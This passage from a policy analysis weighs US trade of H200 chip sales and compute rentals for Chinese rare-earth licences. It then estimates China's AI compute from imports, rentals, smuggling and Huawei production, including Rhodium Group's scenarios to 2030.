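Factories use up minerals as they work, while a delivered chip keeps working for years. Suppose the United States delivers 100,000 H200s to China in return for a year of prompt rare-earth licences, and the chips last four years. After that year, American factories have turned most of the metal into motors and missiles and need more, while China still has three-quarters of the chips' working life. If the United States had instead received only a two-month extension of the truce, China would still have 96% of the chips' working life when the extension ended.

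Beijing could then ask for something else in return for the next year's licences. China can keep selling access to the same mines and refineries, but once American chips are sold, the United States has to bargain with future ones. Threatening to refuse those has some force because buyers want newer models, but less against a government that already limits imports of American chips.

The imbalance is smaller than this example suggests. Chips lose value as better ones appear. American companies can use a year of uninterrupted supply to stockpile dysprosium, and China can no more take back a magnet inside a finished missile than the United States can take back a delivered chip. Cutting off minerals also hurts China, because each interruption gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries that would otherwise lose money. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer 2026), a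 Council on Foreign Relations report, proposes that the United States and its allies create protected demand for minerals from elsewhere. But new refineries take years to build, and Beijing can stop issuing licences at any time before they are ready.

Delivering the chips in stages would reduce the risk. If the United States sent the 100,000 chips in twelve monthly lots and China held back minerals in the fourth month, China would have received only 25,000 by then. The H200 rule has no such schedule, and Beijing's import limits kept most of the approved chips out of Chinese data centres.

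Those limits also suggest that H200 licences are worth little in negotiations with the Chinese government. Alibaba and Tencent want the chips badly, but the officials who control dysprosium have been telling companies to use Chinese chips where they can. These officials' public complaints focus on new controls, blacklists and American rules that apply in other countries. A promise to hold off on further restrictions may therefore secure more minerals than a shipment of chips would, and Washington could later withdraw the promise.

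### A concession on rented computing power

Washington could also offer rentals. BIS already decides rental applications one by one, so it could approve some for only as long as the truce lasts. If China then held back minerals, BIS could end the rentals, and the chips would still be outside China, in Osaka or Johor.

China would keep any models its companies had trained before they lost access to rented chips. A very large training run can take about 60 days, and the current extension of the truce lasts 61 days. A Chinese developer that expected to lose its cluster in January would have good reason to start its most important training run first. BIS could refuse rentals of clusters large enough for such a run and approve rentals for running finished models. China would lose access to these approved rentals as soon as the provider closed the account. This policy would make the concession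 much easier to reverse, if providers can tell training from running finished models.

A cut-off would also hurt data centre owners outside China. An owner would lose its customer and still have to pay for the chips, and if the owner is Malaysian or Japanese, its government will object. The long contracts common in Southeast Asia make this worse. Few owners would build for a tenant whose licence expires every two months.

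One of Rhodium Group's scenarios avoids part of this problem by sending Chinese demand through the large American cloud companies. They have many other customers, and Washington can give them orders directly. But Rhodium Group says this only works if the government first closes off smuggling and unregulated rentals. China has little reason to trade minerals or anything else for computing power that its companies can get without permission.

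### The case for bargaining

The strongest argument for pausing an American export rule in exchange for rare earths is that the United States needs the magnets made from them. A magnet shortage can stop a car factory within weeks, and the missiles that need magnets are part of the national security that chip controls are meant to protect. If the pause keeps dysprosium coming, the United States may be safer on balance, even if some Chinese subsidiaries buy goods they otherwise couldn't.

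The record offers partial support, since the bargain seems to have prevented a cut-off without restoring normal trade. China has kept its October 2025 controls suspended for more than a year, which was the main U.S. request. But Greer was still asking for faster shipments in July and again in November. Bessent credited China with buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but complained about other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

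Bargaining may also reduce tension between the two countries. The summits gave the two governments regular trade meetings and a channel for AI incidents, and China responded more mildly to the November rule than it had to the subsidiaries rule a year earlier. China may have held back because of the truce, because Xi wants to stay close to Trump, or because it decided to wait for Miami. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing cares more about its long-term position than about breakthroughs with this president. If so, it loses little by waiting.

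Supporters can also point out that chip controls lose value over time. If Huawei's chips will match the H200 in a few years, permission to buy H200s will be worth less then, so the United States should trade it for concessions now. This argument is stronger for older chips than for the newest ones, which are the hardest for China to replace.

### The case against

Once officials trade a control for something else, China has a reason to treat every control as negotiable. In 2023 BIS wrote that economic concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. Two years later, in return for minerals, the government suspended a rule that BIS had justified on security grounds and that had been in effect for six weeks. Either the rule was less necessary than BIS had claimed, or the United States accepted a security risk to end a supply crisis. The second is a defensible choice, but in both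 cases Beijing learned that the United States would suspend a security control in exchange for minerals.

China also learned that retaliation works. It answered the subsidiaries rule within ten days and got it suspended within six weeks. A Chinese official who had argued for restraint in October 2025 would have struggled to make that case again. The November 2026 rule suggests that retaliation does not always work, since Washington issued it days before a summit, while China still controlled the minerals, and did not withdraw it when China threatened countermeasures. It will no longer be evidence of that if the United States weakens it before or soon after 10 January.

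Trump's defence of the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed suggests that trade bargaining can slow enforcement even without a formal deal. Lobbying may also have caused the delay, since Rhodium Group notes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. An official who delays enforcement to please a company can cite the trade talks as the reason.

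Allies have to decide whether to help enforce the controls. In March 2026, a former Biden official warned that requiring licences for every country looked like leverage over allies. Washington is now asking Malaysia and Singapore to accept delays for their own companies and to investigate Chinese tenants, arguing that Chinese access to this computing power is dangerous. If it later gives Chinese companies the same access in exchange for dysprosium, Malaysian data centres will have turned away customers to protect an American bargaining position, and Malaysia's government will be slower to help next time.

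## How much computing power each option would give China

By about the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to some 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute, according to ChinaTalk. That is about 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. They owned nearly two-thirds of the 2.8 million and rented the rest abroad.

### China's compute at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria added up four sources:

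| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are the most reliable because they are based largely on company reports. Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total, and Alibaba's chip unit was a distant second with about 70,000. Estimates of the overall total range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling estimate with Epoch AI's higher figure of 660,000 raises the total to about 3.05 million.

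Nick Corvino's matching estimate starts from how much work China's chips do. He estimated that the country's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and surveillance need 237,000 H100s running continuously. Business customers were the largest group, at about 50,000, while 300 million casual users needed only about 1,000. Deployed chips are busy around 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000 of them. Corvino also estimated that training takes 298 million chip-hours a year. Each training chip supplies about 2,336 hours a year, so training requires another 128,000 chips. The total is roughly 558,000 chips, which he multiplied by five to allow for idle chips.

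A Chinese government official said in a speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so the total would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If the official meant 8-bit operations, the total would be about 800,000.

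Customs records lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, is in China and 72% is in the United States. Ten percent of 20 million is 2 million.

### What Chinese factories can add

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. If Huawei keeps its share of Chinese production, all Chinese chipmakers together will make the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s.

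Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. About 430,000 of its 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the US controls of December 2024 or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. At ChinaTalk and Epoch AI's conversion rates, those 510,000 chips supply about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or 42% of the year's total. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

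Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case in which Chinese memory plants expand 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. The difference between the two cases is larger than all the compute China has now, so any forecast for 2030 depends heavily on how much Chinese memory plants expand.

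Imports could add compute much sooner than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States sells China 3 million H200s in 2026, fewer than the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to export. China could not produce that much computing power domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about three and a half years to match it.

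### The options in one unit

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and legal limits in total processing performance (TPP) convert at 15,832 per H100.

| Measure | Arithmetic | H100-equivalents | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence threshold for rentals, November 2026 | 12 million TPP ÷ 15,832 | 758 | Legal limit on chips in use at one time |
| A middle-tier country's cap under the AI Diffusion Framework | 790 million TPP ÷ 15,832 | 49,900 | Legal limit on three years of imports, never enforced |
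| One customer's H200s | 75,000 × 1 | 75,000 | Legal limit on purchases |
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 chips × 1 (H200) to 1.32 (AMD's MI325X) | 880,000 to 1.16 million | Permission to ship, mostly unused |
| Chinese rentals | King's lower estimate to ChinaTalk's median | 670,000 to 1.03 million | Stock, though customers don't own it |
| Smuggling through 2025 | Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | Stock |
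| Smuggling during 2025 | Epoch AI's median | 480,000 | Flow over one year |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 1.5 million chips × 0.59 | 880,000 | Flow over one year |

The figures in this column can't be meaningfully added together, because some overlap and others are upper limits. The stock of chips smuggled through 2025 already includes those smuggled during 2025. The country cap limited what Malaysian companies could import, and their Chinese customers could have rented anywhere from none to all of those chips. A licence for 75,000 H200s is also an upper limit, and several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each by November 2026.

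Bought and rented chips become easier to compare if each amount is multiplied by the time China can use it. If a chip lasts four years, as RAND's commentary assumes at the upper end:

- 75,000 H200s supply 300,000 chip-years.
- Tencent's rental in Osaka supplies 12,500 × 3 = 37,500 chip-years.
- All Chinese rentals, at King's lower estimate, supply 670,000 chip-years per year.
- The 879,868 approved chips would supply at least 3.5 million chip-years if they all arrived.

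Six months of sales approvals allowed China as much computing power as five years of renting at King's lower estimate. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of sales relative to renting, because a bought chip is four years old by the end of that period, while a renter can switch to a newer model when its contract ends.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group compared how two policies would affect the American lead in compute. It measured the lead as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

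Rhodium Group modelled two scenarios to 2030, each with both a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. In the first, Trump makes deals with China and steers Chinese demand for rented compute to the American hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
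|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through hyperscalers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the first scenario, the lead peaks at sevenfold, and Chinese companies then catch up somewhat. Strict enforcement doubles the lead from sixfold to twelvefold. If the lead would otherwise be sixfold in 2027, strict enforcement would halve Chinese companies' compute. A cut of that size is plausible, since rented and smuggled chips made up 52% of ChinaTalk's total. Enforcement can't remove smuggled chips that have already arrived, but a large share of China's compute in 2027 would be new.

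Both scenarios assume that the government has closed off smuggling and unregulated rentals, so hyperscaler rentals would replace those sources instead of adding to them.

The 2030 ratios are easier to compare as percentages. If the United States has 100 units of compute in every case, Chinese companies have:

- 6 units with strict enforcement and weak production
- 20 with strict enforcement and strong production
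- 20 with hyperscaler rentals and weak production
- 33 with hyperscaler rentals and strong production.

Stronger Chinese production and the looser American policy each add 13 or 14 units, regardless of the other. By 2030, Chinese memory and chip factories therefore matter about as much as American policy on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales combined. Rhodium Group rounded its ratios to whole numbers, so the close match is partly luck, but small changes to the ratios would still leave the two effects roughly equal.

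The strong production case looks very optimistic compared with Epoch AI's projections for Huawei. Suppose Nvidia's output in 2030 only matches the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI expects for 2028, and 72% of it goes to the United States. The United States would then add 72 million in 2030, which is 4 to 6 times the 12 to 18 million Huawei would add in Epoch AI's optimistic case. That is in line with Rhodium Group's lead of 5, but Rhodium Group's ratio covers all installed chips, not just those added in 2030, and the American advantage would have been much greater in the preceding years. For the lead in installed chips to fall to 5 under strict enforcement, China would probably need to expand faster than in Epoch AI's optimistic case, or American growth would have to slow.

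The size of the US lead also depends on which compute is counted as China's, and a narrower count makes the ban look more effective. A 72% share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would give the United States 14.4 million, about 5 times the 2.8 million available to Chinese companies and 8 times the 1.8 million inside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lead of more than 20 times for 2026 because it leaves out rented compute and projects that China will own less than 5% as much as the United States.

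A chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents from a hyperscaler could count on both sides of Rhodium Group's ratio, because it is installed in the United States but available to a Chinese company. With weak production, the looser policy gives Chinese companies 14 more units in 2030. If all 14 were in American data centres, non-Chinese customers would have only 86 of the 100 units there, which is 4.3 times as much computing power as Chinese users would have, instead of 5 times.

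Whether 2027 or 2030 matters more depends on how quickly AI begins to improve itself. Developers already use AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Rhodium Group thinks "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, may be near. If the first country to get there gains a lasting lead, doubling the gap in 2027 could matter a great deal even if the gap shrinks by 2030. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls make similar arguments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who expect gradual progress put more weight on keeping China dependent on American chips.

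### When one route closes

If the new rule ended all the rentals in King's lower estimate, Chinese companies would lose 670,000 H100-equivalents. The lasting loss would be smaller, because some of the demand would move elsewhere:

lasting loss = compute cut off × (1 − share replaced)

To replace a third of the lost computing power, smugglers would have to bring in about 223,000 more H100-equivalents, or about 89,000 more Blackwell chips. That would increase the 2025 smuggling flow by nearly half, and China would still lose 447,000 H100-equivalents. To replace all of the lost computing power within a year, smugglers would have to more than double the 2025 flow. The rule would therefore probably reduce China's computing power even if it caused a good deal of smuggling.

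The rule may also make chips easier for smugglers to find. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A rushed sale in Malaysia would give a front company a good opportunity to buy them. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which would limit the supply of new chips but not of used ones.

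Smuggling appears to have continued on a large scale in 2026, while most foreign rentals were still legal. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade that year. If this was all AI servers at the price in the Supermicro case ($2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents), it would amount to about 620,000 H100-equivalents. The true number is probably lower, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers. However, the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. Over the previous two years, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

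SemiAnalysis also says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At Humain's planned ratio of chips to power, that is about 480,000 chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents if they are all Blackwells. The H100-equivalent figure is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025, but within its range. It may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Cheap legal rentals evidently did not satisfy the buyers of smuggled chips. Some Chinese companies need chips at home because the law restricts sending user data abroad, and some may not want a foreign cloud provider to see their work. These companies would gain little from a new rental scheme. Other companies use rented and smuggled chips interchangeably and will move to whichever is cheaper or safer.

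American data centres are the easiest replacement for foreign rentals, because the new rule doesn't cover them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. King's lower estimate would take up less than 5% of that. Not all of it is for rent, since Meta has no cloud division and the others use many of their chips themselves, but Chinese customers could probably rent capacity if they paid enough. The November rule could push Chinese demand towards American hyperscalers without any deal between the two governments, much as in Rhodium Group's first scenario.

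H200 imports could also replace rentals. If the reported 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong, Beijing could make up for most of a loss of 670,000 by letting them in. For the rental rule to have its full effect, a government would also have to reconsider the H200 licences, as Rhodium Group assumes in its strict scenario.

Chinese companies can also make more use of the chips they already have. By Corvino's figures, about 560,000 of their 2.8 million chips, or 20%, are in use at any moment. Without the 1 million they rent, they would need to have about 31% of the remaining 1.8 million in use to do the same work. Some of that increase will happen anyway as companies install new chips, but chips still in a warehouse can't take over a training run immediately, and a model that needs Blackwells may not run well on older chips.

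Chinese demand for compute is also growing fast enough to use supply from several sources at once. Corvino's method implies that China would need about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if its use of AI doubled during the year, and about 11 million if it grew fivefold. A year of Chinese production and another 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise the present 2.8 million to only about 4.4 million. With such a shortage, legal sales may lower the price of smuggled chips without ending the smuggling.

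### What compute totals leave out

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip can calculate, but when a model answers a user, the chip often spends more time reading from memory than calculating. The measure can therefore understate how useful a chip is for running finished models, most clearly with Nvidia's H20. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though ChinaTalk considers each one arguably better than an H100 at this work. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million. The higher total would be wrong for training, but perhaps a better measure of China's capacity to serve chatbots.

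Chinese chips also compare better on memory bandwidth than on calculating speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT calculates half as fast as an H100 but reads its memory about as quickly. If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its expected output in 2028 is about 1% of Nvidia's measured by calculating speed and 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth.

Networking matters most when thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 chips to make up for its weaker chips, but data moving between distant chips must share links that can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

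Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same type of Nvidia chip produced 1,920 or 9,228 units of text per second, depending on the software that ran the model. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. Chinese chips may therefore deliver less than their rated computing power until Huawei's software improves.

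A national total also doesn't show how widely the chips are scattered. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Chips in many small clusters can serve customers well but are harder to combine for one large training run. Smuggled chips are especially hard to combine because they arrive in batches and Nvidia won't repair them.

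The totals also don't reflect differences in how reliable the access is. A Chinese company that owns an H200 can plan three years of work on it, while one that rents the same chip in Johor has to consider that its provider may lose permission to rent it out within months. A company with both may use rented chips for short projects and its own for long ones, so losing a rental could do less damage than the number of chips suggests. But a company like Moonshot, which seems to own few chips, is less able to divide its work this way.

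More compute does not translate directly into better models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares each part of the AI industry and rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models. Chinese developers reached that level with perhaps a fifth of the compute installed in the United States. Efficient training methods and the chance to learn from American models probably made up much of the difference. Neither gives a company more chips to serve its users, so a shortage of compute may limit how many people can use Chinese models before it limits how good the models are.
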